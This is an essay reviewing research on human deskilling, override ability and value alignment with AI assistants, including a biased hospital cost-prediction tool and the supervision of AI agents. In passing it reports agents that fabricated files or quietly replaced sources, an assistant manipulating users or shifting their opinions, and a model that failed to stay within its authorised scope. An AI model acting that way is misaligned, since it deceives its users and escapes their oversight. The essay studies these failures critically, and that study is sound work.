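# Keeping the skill to act without an AI assistant: human ability, override and value alignment

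## What it means to be able to act without the assistant

An AI assistant is an AI system that advises a person on a task or carries out part of it. The term covers a risk score beside a patient's name in hospital records, a program that drafts letters, and an agent that books a whole trip from one instruction. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines a narrower, "advanced" kind as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations.

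An assistant can act differently from how its user expects. Someone then has to notice and act, and the user is the obvious person to do it. But people who hand a task to an assistant get less practice at it. Some may lose the ability to do it alone, and people who start out with an assistant may never gain it.

### Stopping, judging and doing

"Being able to act without the assistant" conflates three abilities: stopping the assistant, judging its work, and doing the work oneself. For example, a tenant in Lisbon who knows no Portuguese might have a translation app write a letter of complaint to her landlord. She can stop the app by closing it or by not sending the letter. But she can't read the letter, so she can't judge it or write a better one. After a year of lessons, she might well be able to spot a bad letter but still not be able to write a decent one.

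An override is any rejection or reversal of what an assistant proposes or does. It is a stop if it only halts the assistant, and a takeover if the person then does the task instead. The tenant can manage a stop, but her boiler stays broken, which is tolerable for a week or two. When a task can't wait, such as treating a patient who is getting worse, a stop without a takeover may leave things worse than before. A takeover needs unaided skill, the ability to do the task acceptably without the assistant. The person doesn't have to do it as well as the assistant would, and in an emergency, doing it acceptably is often what matters.

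Being able to stop the assistant is useful only if the user can judge its work. Without that judgement, the tenant has no reason to withhold one letter and send another. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper on medical training, describes a professional with the same problem. A second-year resident hands in an AI-written clinical note, flawless in structure and detail, and then struggles to explain its reasoning. The paper labels a task "Substitute" when the learner lacks the knowledge to do it and so can't independently verify the AI's output.

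Judging an assistant's work also requires some sense of how good one's own judgement is, and beginners tend to be poor at this. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working through virtual patients, in which 95 to 98% overestimated their own performance. In another study they cite, of 80 student teams, faculty rated diagnostic accuracy at 23 to 74%, while the students' confidence ranged from 71 to 86%. Discussing the case as a team narrowed the gap but did not close it. Both studies compared students' confidence with their own work, so they are only indirect evidence of how well students would check an AI's work.

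### Mistakes and divergence

Suppose the tenant's letter turns out badly. There are several ways this could have happened.

The app may have translated "boiler" as "kettle". That is a plain mistake, because the tenant and the app's developer would agree on what a good letter looks like, and the app failed to write one.

Or the developer may have trained the app to produce text that readers rate as fluent, while the tenant wanted a letter that would count as formal notice under her lease. Fluency is then the app's target, the measurable quantity its developer built or trained it to improve. A letter can score very well on fluency even if the app has cut the clumsy clause that gave it legal force.

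The remaining, subtler possibility is that the app gives politeness more weight relative to frankness than the tenant would. She cares about both, and both shape the letter. Nothing in it is exactly wrong, but her demand comes out as a request.

Only the different target and the different weighting are cases of divergence, in which the assistant's task definition (what counts as doing the task well) or values lead to a different action than the user's would. A divergence and a mistake can look the same to the person holding the bad letter, but they need different remedies. Making the model more accurate reduces mistakes but doesn't correct a divergence, because the assistant is still working from a different task definition or different values.

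### A tool that predicted cost

One well-measured example comes from American healthcare. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial tool that health systems across the United States used to pick patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments, but they are expensive, so health systems ration the places. By industry estimates, similar tools sort roughly 200 million people a year.

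Clinicians wanted to know which patients had the greatest health needs, on the assumption that those patients would benefit most from the extra care. The tool instead used one year's insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race) to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Sicker people generally cost more, so cost looks like a fair stand-in for need, and most of the industry treated it as one.

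At the hospital that supplied the data, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme. If the score was above the 55th, the patient's primary-care doctor received some background data and a prompt to consider enrolment.

The researchers had scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At a given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

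The tool did, however, predict costs well, which was what it was built to do. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs: $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that go with poverty, such as transport and the demands of work or childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. They write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". The case belongs under divergence because a better cost model would have had the same problem.

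They also trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring group for the model that predicted total costs, 21.0% for avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% for chronic conditions that flared up during the year. All three models predicted one another's targets reasonably well, so a buyer who compared only their accuracy would have seen little difference between them.

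Doctors could have corrected some of this bias, because they made the final decision on many patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If enrolment had followed the score alone, with chance deciding among patients who had similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each score band would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected at most a small part of the bias, and possibly none, since the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Eligibility rules and the practice a patient attended also affected enrolment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the doctors' decisions.

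The doctors may have corrected so little partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Poor medical skill seems a less likely explanation. A doctor can judge how ill one patient is, but seeing that a score ranks a whole group too low requires comparing thousands of patients with equal scores, and a doctor working through a list of referrals doesn't see that comparison. Staff who screen child-welfare reports with the help of a risk score are in a similar position. Doctors also couldn't have taken over the tool's whole job, since no doctor can rank tens of thousands of patients by hand. Exposing this divergence took statistical skill and access to the tool's inputs and outputs, which outsiders rarely get.

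Changing what the algorithm predicted reduced the bias. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, its staff repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. However, a combined target requires someone to decide how much weight to give cost relative to health, and people may dispute that choice.

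### Aligned with whom?

Value alignment means making an assistant act on the aims and values of the people it should serve. In the hospital case, it is not obvious who those people are. The health system ran the programme partly to reduce costs, while the doctor wanted to find the patients who needed help. The patients had the most at stake but never used the tool.

Gabriel and colleagues, who list this case among real examples of misalignment, argue that alignment is a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. Users have their own preferences and interests. Developers usually try to satisfy users, but a company also has to make money, and a state developer may have national goals. Society includes people who don't use the assistant but are affected by it, such as the patients if the doctor is the user. They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately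 favours one party at another's expense, and they name six ways this can happen.

| Party favoured | Party that pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | The assistant manipulates the user to serve its own goal |
| Assistant | Society | The manipulation spreads misinformation |
| User | Society | The user gains the means to dominate other people |
| Developer | User | The design steers the user towards the developer's goals |
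| Developer | Society | The product pays off for its maker and damages valuable institutions |
| Society | User | Security measures restrict the user's freedom too far |

They add two kinds of harm that benefit nobody, one to the user and one to society. Examples include an accident or a long-term loss of mental skill.

The word "disproportionately" matters because some conflict among the four is normal, and serving one of them often means departing from what another wants. Strong privacy protections, for instance, please users but deprive the developer of valuable data. Gabriel and colleagues don't count that as a moral failing, though it may be bad business. They judge what is proportionate by principles that come out of fair public deliberation. That approach is reasonable, but it won't help a hospital that has to decide next month how to weigh cost against illness.

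So an assistant that always does what its user wants is not necessarily aligned. Users sometimes want to harm other people. They can also be misinformed about their own interests, which is one reason the authors reject clicks and choices as a sufficient guide. When an assistant and its user disagree, then, the assistant is not necessarily wrong. For example, if a doctor overrides a fair score to get a friend onto the programme, the score is closer than the doctor's decision to what society has reason to want.

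Skill loss is hard to place in this scheme. Gabriel and colleagues give "cognitive deskilling" as an example of harm that benefits no one, but in the same chapter they warn that developers may cultivate dependence when locking users in is profitable. If a developer earns more because its users can no longer manage alone, it benefits from their skill loss, which then belongs in the table's fourth row.

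### Losing a skill and never having it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the assistant did the work from the start. Tsim and colleagues discuss both alongside "mis-skilling", in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that appears sound.

A surgeon who has stopped practising a technique and a student who never learned it may perform equally badly, but researchers need different evidence to show why. To detect deskilling, they compare a person's unaided work before and after a period of using the assistant. To detect never-skilling, they need a second group of people who learned without the assistant, because the student has no earlier skill to measure against. Such groups will get harder to find. In the survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5% of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools for clinical decisions,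 writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI.

The difference also matters for noticing divergence. Tsim and colleagues describe an experienced clinician who quickly recognises which parts of a diagnosis she can work out herself and which need the AI's help. A first-year student often can't do this, because she does not yet have the knowledge to tell them apart. A further worry, more conjecture than finding, is that someone who has only ever worked with the assistant may take its target for the task itself. Someone who learned the job beforehand can compare that target with her own understanding of the task, which she may keep even after losing the practical skill. A nurse who trained on a cost-based score, however, could come to believe that "high need" simply means a high score, and would then see no divergence between the two.

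### Four views

There are four broad views on what to do about people's ability to act without an assistant. The first is that people should keep the skill, because someone who can't do a task can't easily tell when an assistant is doing the wrong one, let alone take over from it. The second is that people should let some skills go, because practice takes time and attention that may do more good elsewhere. The third focuses on the assistant's deference, its readiness to let the user decide, stop it or correct it, rather than on the user's skill. The fourth is that developers should build assistants that strengthen users' skill during the work, so that people get help and can still manage without it.

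## The case for keeping the skill

People who want to preserve unaided skill usually worry about either safety or self-government. Some think somebody has to catch the assistant's mistakes, and doubt that anyone can do so without knowing the work. Others worry that people who stop doing a piece of work may lose their say over what counts as doing it well. An assistant that never made a mistake would resolve only the worry about safety.

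### Knowing when to stop a machine

Wiener (1960), a mathematician at MIT, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people might be able to stop a machine and still fail to do so in time. His main example was a kind of checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He disagreed with the common assumption that people can always correct a machine they have made. He thought this was true only in theory, because they might not understand what the machine did until long after it had finished.

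He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients' muscles work but they can't sense where their limbs are, so they can't stand up. His industrial example is a bottle factory run by a program that maximises output. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the program off at any time, but he didn't know he had a reason to. The program's goal also differed from the owner's, since it maximised output and he wanted sales.

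Wiener argued that if people use a machine with which they "cannot efficiently interfere", because it acts too fast and too irrevocably, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Read strictly, this calls for value alignment in cases where human control has already failed. People who want to keep the skill would rather avoid that position. Wiener gives them some support, since he also wrote that human understanding of machines should develop in step with the machines' performance, but he doesn't explain how people who could once step in might lose the ability.

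### How the practice disappears

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covered industrial plants and, to a lesser extent, cockpits. Designers who thought human operators were unreliable automated as much of the work as they could. The operators were left with the tasks the designers had not worked out how to automate, which in practice meant watching the automatic controller and taking over when it failed.

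An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. Bainbridge argues that this skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a beginner again. When he takes over, he can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. Something has probably already gone wrong by then, and the plant needs unusual handling from someone with above-average skill.

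Knowledge also depends on practice. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They mostly forget classroom teaching that doesn't include practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would never gain those skills, which is now called never-skilling. She also expected the former manual operators to lose their skills, which is now called deskilling.

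She also noticed a loss that practice can't prevent. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't get that time, so even if his skill is intact, he starts by acting on very little information.

The automated systems that work best need human intervention least often, so their operators get the least practice and may need the most expensive training.

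Some parts of Bainbridge's five-page argument rest on more evidence than others. She cites studies that compare experienced with inexperienced operators, but none that followed the same operators as their manual skill declined. Her account has still lasted. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to identify where the ironies persist.

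### Supervising an agent

Unlike the control room operator, who loses skill because he has too little to do, someone supervising an AI agent (an assistant that carries out many steps on its own) is usually busy. She reads the agent's plans, answers its requests for permission and checks its results, often while trying to get her own work done. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" to sum up their argument that this supervision wears down the abilities it requires.

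Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent produces reasoning, plans, tool choices and file changes faster than a person can read them. It also asks for approval so often that users stop looking closely at what they approve and rely on shortcuts. In a study they cite by Dhanorkar and colleagues, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts save time, but people keep their critical judgement by looking for evidence and doubting claims, and each shortcut removes a chance to do so. This leaves users slightly worse at judging the next plan. Beginners may never learn to judge plans well, and careless approvals may even be used to train the agent.

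If this is right, keeping the user busy won't preserve her skill, because she can approve plans all day without getting better at making them.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. This is a real difference, and it shows that supervising an agent is harder than reading search results, but it doesn't settle whether people can learn to do it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite users' own reports of fading attention and an early brain-recording study, which found weaker connectivity between brain regions while people wrote essays with a language model. Neither kind of evidence establishes the long-run decline their slogan implies, in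 which a person who has supervised agents for a year catches fewer errors than she did at the start. That decline is the least secure part of their position paper.

Another objection is that better alignment will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated alignment that good, and that an agent flexible enough to serve users with conflicting needs will sometimes fail one of them. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the release in September 2026 after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The reply therefore holds for now, but a future assistant could stay in scope so reliably that human checking would add little.

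### Why the check has to be independent

A user can carefully check every step of an assistant's work and still miss its errors if she makes the same ones. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) calculates this effect for software security, where AI models now write code, defend it and test it for weaknesses. The same calculation applies to a person checking a machine.

Let $x$ be a case, such as one letter or one patient. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the assistant gets the case wrong, and $t(x)$ the probability that the checker misses the error if there is one. Suppose that, for any given case, the assistant's luck and the checker's luck are unrelated. The share of all cases in which an error gets past both is then

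$$P_{\text{esc}} = \mathbb{E}[b(x)\,t(x)] = \mathbb{E}[b(x)]\;\mathbb{E}[t(x)] + \mathrm{Cov}(b(x), t(x)).$$

Multiplying the assistant's average error rate by the checker's average miss rate leaves out the covariance between the two rates. This covariance is positive when the checker tends to miss errors in the same cases where the assistant tends to make them.

Suppose a volunteer at a tenants' advice office checks 1,000 letters translated by an app, 800 of them routine and 200 unusual. The app gets 20 routine letters and 80 unusual ones wrong, an overall error rate of 10%. The volunteer learned formal Portuguese by reading the app's letters, so its odd phrases look normal to her. She misses 5% of the faulty routine letters and 80% of the faulty unusual ones. Weighted by the number of letters of each kind, her average miss rate is 20%. Multiplying this by the app's 10% error rate predicts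 that 20 faulty letters will get through, but 65 do, one routine and 64 unusual. A colleague who learned Portuguese in a law office and misses 20% of the faulty letters of each kind has the same average miss rate, but would let only 20 through.

Ghanem proposes measuring this with the ratio of actual escapes to predicted ones. The ratio is 1 for the colleague and 3.25 for the volunteer. He stresses that independence is a property of a particular person and assistant together, so the same person can be independent of one assistant but not of another. Perfect independence is unlikely, because some cases are hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written separately from the same specification, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

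A person can also lose independence through exposure to an assistant. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which participants with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Ghanem thinks they adopted the assistant's assumptions along with its suggestions. The result fits that explanation, but overconfidence alone would produce much the same result.

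The formula also shows that independence is worthless without skill. A checker who misses every error has a covariance of zero, because her miss rate is 100% in every case. Skill lowers the average miss rate, and looking at the work in a separate way lowers the covariance. An effective check needs both, so how people keep their skill matters as well as whether they keep it. A veteran who has read the assistant's answer first every day for ten years may still be able to do the job but no longer be much of a check on the assistant.

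None of this proves that the checker must be a person, an objection Ghanem takes seriously. In an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, a majority vote among three programs written by AI agents cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Conventional software tools that test code for specific faults don't share a language model's tendencies. For plain mistakes, such checks may well work better than a tired human.

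Machine checks do worse with divergence, because they compare the work with a stated requirement and can't tell whether the requirement is the right one. A second program that compared the hospital tool's predictions with patients' actual costs would have passed it, since the tool predicted costs well. Ghanem therefore argues that only the people whose aims a system serves should decide what it ought to do. He bases this on their right to decide and doesn't claim that they decide well. Advocates of keeping the skill have to add that people who no longer know the work will use that right badly, which seems likely, but his argument doesn't establish it.

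### When the user can't see the divergence

The safety argument fails if a skilled user can't detect a divergence, and there are good reasons to think she often can't.

Bainbridge pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But the company installed the computer because it thought human judgement inadequate, so it is unclear why the operator's opinion should prevail when the two disagree. She calls this monitoring "an impossible task". It also takes sustained attention, and even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour. Operators who have to write down readings to stay alert can do so without noticing what the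 numbers are.

Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for human skill to help. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to these. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

The doctors in the hospital case were medically skilled but still corrected little or none of the tool's bias. Some agents also hide their failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite work on agents that fabricated files or quietly replaced a source they couldn't reach.

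So skilled users will not always notice a problem. One better defence of the safety argument starts with Bainbridge's question about whether a decision looks acceptable, which a user can often answer without following the assistant's reasoning. A factory owner who knows the bottle trade can see that the warehouse is filling up without reading the program. His knowledge helps as long as the results reach him while he can still act on them. The doctors never had that advantage, because the patients the tool had passed over did not appear on their lists.

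Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people can use a system responsibly without understanding its inner workings, provided they have a similar kind of well-trained judgement and some minimum knowledge of what the system does. Their main example is a military targeting system, which can correctly identify someone as an enemy combatant whom soldiers may lawfully attack, but miss features of the situation that a good soldier would recognise as making the attack wrong.

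They argue in part that nobody can write such judgement down as rules, since engineers would otherwise have programmed it into the machine. This reasoning is weak because a model that learns from examples doesn't need written rules either, so it may be able to learn a skill that nobody can write down. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on this claim, but it applies only while a person can still act. They accept that there may be nobody able to halt a mistaken attack by an autonomous weapon beyond the range of its operator's connection.

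Designers can also make the assistant easier to follow. Bainbridge held that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make those decisions by methods and at a pace the operators can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. Skill is then useful only with an assistant the operators can follow, and designing it that way can reduce the plant's performance.

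The safety argument for keeping the skill also holds if users never detect a fault themselves, because somebody else may find it, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. A hospital that switches off a biased tool on a researcher's advice still has to choose patients the next morning, so it needs people who can do that acceptably without the tool. This argument supports a weaker conclusion than advocates usually want, because it requires enough skilled people within reach but doesn't require every user to be one of them.

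The skill to act without an assistant is a poor safeguard when harm comes quickly, stays hidden or can't be undone. In those cases, developers have to get the assistant's aims right before anyone uses it, as Wiener advised.

### Autonomy within a field

Even if a developer got the aims right and the assistant made no errors, a person might still object to becoming someone who merely signs off the work. According to *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), she would be losing autonomy, the ability to decide and act on values that are significantly one's own. The paper points out that a person can lose autonomy in one field while keeping it everywhere else. A judge who relies on a risk score may have little autonomy in parole decisions and a great deal in bringing up her children.

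In this account, autonomy within a field has two components. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgements in that field. Authentic value-formation is the ability to form genuine values and preferences about the work, such as a judge's view of how much a prisoner's remorse should count.

Competence, as they describe it, includes a sense of when to doubt. Most tools give some sign when something is wrong. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and a radiologist who sees a patient breathing when he should be holding his breath knows that the scan will be poor. An AI system usually gives no such sign, and its answers may sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. Its user can't tell when to stop relying on it and think for herself, so she can't tell when her decisions no longer serve her aims.

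Buijsman and colleagues say it may not be a problem if a programmer gets worse at writing code alone but produces better code with an assistant, and they say much the same about mental arithmetic. They are more concerned about people losing the ability to make decisions and losing control over their own values. Skills can come back, sometimes as soon as the assistant is gone. A shift in values is harder to reverse, because a person uses those same values to judge whether anything is wrong.

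People's values change all the time, often for the better. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change counts as a person's own only if she can become aware of it. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts on whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant biased towards one answer. Those with the assistant were more likely to argue its side, and to take that side when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing views, and only 30% when it went against them. In another experiment, by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased assistant kept making the same kind of error after they lost access to it. Both experiments were short, and Vicente and Matute tested only one unaided task, so the idea that such shifts build up over years is an extrapolation.

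### What practice teaches

These experiments concern assistants that change a user's values without the user noticing. Advocates of keeping the skill often hold the stronger view that people discover what they value in their work largely by doing it.

A teacher in her first year of marking essays believes in clear prose and marks accordingly. She gives a low mark to a clumsy essay with a real idea in it, then feels that this was wrong. She rereads the essay, raises the mark, and has to decide how to mark the next one, which is tidy but empty. After a few hundred essays, she has a view about originality and polish that she could not have stated at the start, because she had never had to choose between them. If an assistant had marked the essays and shown her plausible scores, she would probably still say only that she believed in clear prose.

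In the Aristotelian tradition, as Wood and Rebera describe it, a person with good practical judgement sees what matters in a situation and responds to it, mostly without consulting rules. This ability comes from character, experience and trained intuition. On this account, the teacher's values and skill are hard to separate, since much of what she has learned is to notice what matters.

Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, applies this line of thought to technology. She argues that people need moral skills before they can develop practical wisdom and a good character, and she discusses how automated weapons, new media and social robots could affect those skills. Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. By that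 definition, the teacher with the column of scores is at risk of moral deskilling, or of never-skilling if she has used the assistant from the start.

Vallor doesn't claim that the decline is certain. She thinks technology could also improve moral skills, though she adds that market and cultural forces were not pushing in that direction when she wrote. Moral deskilling is also not an established finding. The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University, treats it as an open question whether automating moral decisions weakens moral skill the way automating other tasks weakens other skills.

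### An assistant with a weak guide

If practice teaches people what they value, losing that practice also makes value alignment harder. A developer who wants an assistant to act on the teacher's values has to learn them mainly from the teacher.

The developer could record her values while she still marks essays herself and build the assistant around them. That would work until something new arrived, such as an essay drawn as a comic strip. Her recorded values wouldn't cover it, and she would be too out of practice to extend them. The assistant could instead keep learning from her present choices. But she would mostly be accepting scores the assistant proposed, so its picture of her values would increasingly reflect its own earlier output. In both cases the assistant might match every available record of what she wants and still mark essays in a way she would have rejected when she did the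 work herself.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why more data about her choices would not fix this. It argues that a person's choices reflect her values but also impulse, habit, social pressure and everything else that affects behaviour. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Similarly, the teacher's click on "accept" looks the same whether she agrees with the score, has absorbed the assistant's standards or wants to go to bed. The paper calls for developers to represent values in a richer form that includes people's reasons, so that a system can distinguish drift from a change of mind that someone would endorse on reflection. That could help a great deal with a user who has reasons to give, but it would help less with one who has stopped forming them.

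### Values without the work

The self-government argument fails, however, if people can form their values without doing the work, and to some extent they can. Film critics who have never directed a film hold detailed and defensible views about directing. Patients know much about how a doctor should break bad news, and some of it they know better than the doctor does. People also learn what matters from books, arguments and the complaints of those affected by the work.

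One reply is that the critic does have a practice, because she has watched thousands of films, committed herself to opinions about them and defended those opinions against people who disagreed. This is a good reply, but it narrows the argument considerably, since it gives the teacher a reason to keep judging essays but not to keep adding up the marks.

Another reply is that people who have had to make trade-offs themselves are better placed to notice when an assistant makes them differently. A frightened patient may see little reason not to extend her appointment by ten minutes, but a doctor with a full waiting room has to weigh that time against the needs of other patients. Many divergences are disagreements about this sort of weighting, as when the translation app puts politeness ahead of frankness. This is a reason to do at least some of the work oneself, under something like its real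 constraints.

The experiments on biased assistants pose a harder problem for advocates of keeping the skill. The people in the study by Jakesch and colleagues were writing short opinion posts, which most adults can do without help, but having that skill did not protect them, and most failed to notice the bias. The participants in Vicente and Matute's experiment kept making the assistant's errors when they later worked alone, so unaided practice did not quickly correct them. Forming a judgement before seeing the assistant's might protect people. Ghanem cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that required this reduced over-reliance. If that is the remedy, the order in which user and assistant look at a case may matter more than how much skill the user has kept.

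Practice does not reliably teach good values either. A young doctor in a hospital where staff take some patients' pain less seriously than others' may learn to do the same without noticing. Her values would then fail the test that Buijsman and colleagues apply to the influence of AI. Defenders of practice can answer that human colleagues differ, so a novice is likely to meet someone who disagrees, whereas a single popular assistant pushes all its users the same way. The strength of this answer depends on how much colleagues in a given hospital differ.

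The old skills may not be the right ones to preserve, either. *Yesterday's virtue ethicists meet tomorrow's high tech* (Curzer, 2018), a response to a later book by Vallor, proposes eight ways the virtues themselves must change in light of technology. Vallor's own account also allows for gains in skill. If an assistant marked the routine exercises and the teacher spent the hours she saved arguing with students about their essays, she might become a better judge of essays than before, and she could do without the skill of marking exercises.

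## The case for letting some skills go

A teacher who hands over marking exercises to an AI assistant gives up one skill and gains time to improve another. Those in favor of letting some skills go think that much of human progress has come from such exchanges, and that critics of deskilling count the lost skill but not what people do with the time they gain. They also think that a person who insists on staying involved can make the result worse.

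### Saving thought for what matters

The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by adding to the "important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". He compared thinking to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, need fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments. Danaher (2018), in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, builds an argument for assistants from this remark. People have limited mental effort, and spending it on trivial matters leaves less for important ones. Assistants take over trivial matters, so it would be good to hand them more.

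This assumes that people will put the effort they save to good use. The writer Nicholas Carr, whose objection Danaher examines, thinks they will instead lose the capacity for hard thought. Carr relies partly on an experiment by van Nimwegen and colleagues that used a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. People whose software showed them the permitted moves were faster at first, but those without this help later made fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better eight months later.

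Danaher accepts that people probably get worse at tasks they hand over, but he doesn't think this alone shows any harm. His bank's software now sorts his spending and suggests savings, so he no longer keeps a tally in his head. He is sure he is losing that ability, but he saves more money each month, and he always found budgeting mind-numbing. A general case against assistants would have to show that the loss spreads to other kinds of thinking, or that it destroys an ability so valuable that life is much worse without it.

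Danaher adds a benefit that Whitehead and Carr overlooked. He cites research by Mullainathan and Shafir in which people short of money, food or time concentrated on the shortage and did worse at other mental tasks. An assistant that took over some of their planning might free them to deal with the shortage.

Practice also lets people act without thinking. An experienced driver changes gear without attending to it, and few people regard this as a loss of autonomy. Danaher asks why acting without thinking should be harmful when a machine makes it possible but not when habit does. One answer is that drivers control their habits, whereas a company controls the machine. He doubts that this is enough, because people also pick up habits they never chose, such as automatically deferring to their social superiors.

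Danaher's advice depends on why a task is worth doing. When people split a restaurant bill, only the right answer matters, so they can leave the arithmetic to a phone. When someone tells a partner "I love you", much of the value may lie in meaning it at that moment. Danaher recommends keeping the ability to do a task unaided if its value lies mainly in doing it, or if the risk of losing access to the assistant is high. He thinks total disconnection is now rare enough that preparing for it may waste effort.

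These are sensible rules for household budgets, and Danaher deliberately limits them to personal life. They fit the hospital tool badly, because it was available every day but predicted the wrong thing. Danaher recognises that companies build assistants for profit and may steer users' choices. He replies that churches and states have long steered people's choices too, often with less competition. That may be true, but someone who can no longer do the task is still poorly placed to notice the steering.

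### Thinking with tools

Cognitive offloading means using something outside your head, such as a shopping list, to reduce mental work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that offloading improves performance at the time but weakens people's unaided memory and skill for whatever they offload. People also often decide when to offload based on mistaken beliefs about their own abilities.

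One response is that the list is part of the shopper's ability, so testing her without it makes little sense. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) defend active externalism, the view that a person's surroundings can help drive her thinking. In their best-known example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook and looks it up as other people would search their memories. Clark and Chalmers argue that what is in the notebook can count among Otto's beliefs. Gertler considers this example the more contentious part of their case. If they are right, taking the notebook away to test what Otto knows would remove part of what he knows.

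In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) cite Clark (2025) to support the view that unaided performance is not the only legitimate benchmark. They also point out that someone who does worse after losing an assistant may have changed or may only lack a good tool, a distinction that is useful even to people who reject the idea of the extended mind. A carpenter cuts wood badly without his saw, but the saw hasn't made him a worse carpenter. To show that an assistant has changed its user, researchers have to compare her later state with what it would have been after a different history, such as working with another assistant or none.

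According to New Scientist, Clark considers extending the mind neither good nor bad in itself, but he worries that people who rely on generative AI and other online services become vulnerable if those services fail.

Research on earlier tools gives some grounds for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving. They also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The calculator studies are the better evidence, although the students also had teachers. The result for older adults may be partly because people stop using technology as their minds fail.

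Margondai and colleagues don't assume that generative AI will follow the same pattern. A calculator does a calculation but leaves its user to decide what to calculate and why, while a language model can also compose an argument. They treat the claim that this does more damage as a hypothesis with early and weak support.

### A tool that chooses what to do

Otto's notebook differs from an AI agent in a more important way. Clark and Chalmers give four conditions for counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind: he uses it constantly, can easily get at the information in it, accepts that information without question, and consciously endorsed it at some time in the past.

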